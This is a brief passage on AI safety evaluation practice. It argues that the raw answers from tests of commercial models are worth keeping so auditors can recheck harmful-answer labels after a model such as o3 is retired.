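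For commercial models, only the second column is possible, so keeping the answers themselves is especially important. Harmful answers may be unsafe to publish, but the team can publish the label for each one and give the answers to an auditor. Anyone who has the answers can check the labels by hand or try a different judge, even after the model is gone. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down its o3 model on December 11, 2026, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a test of it.
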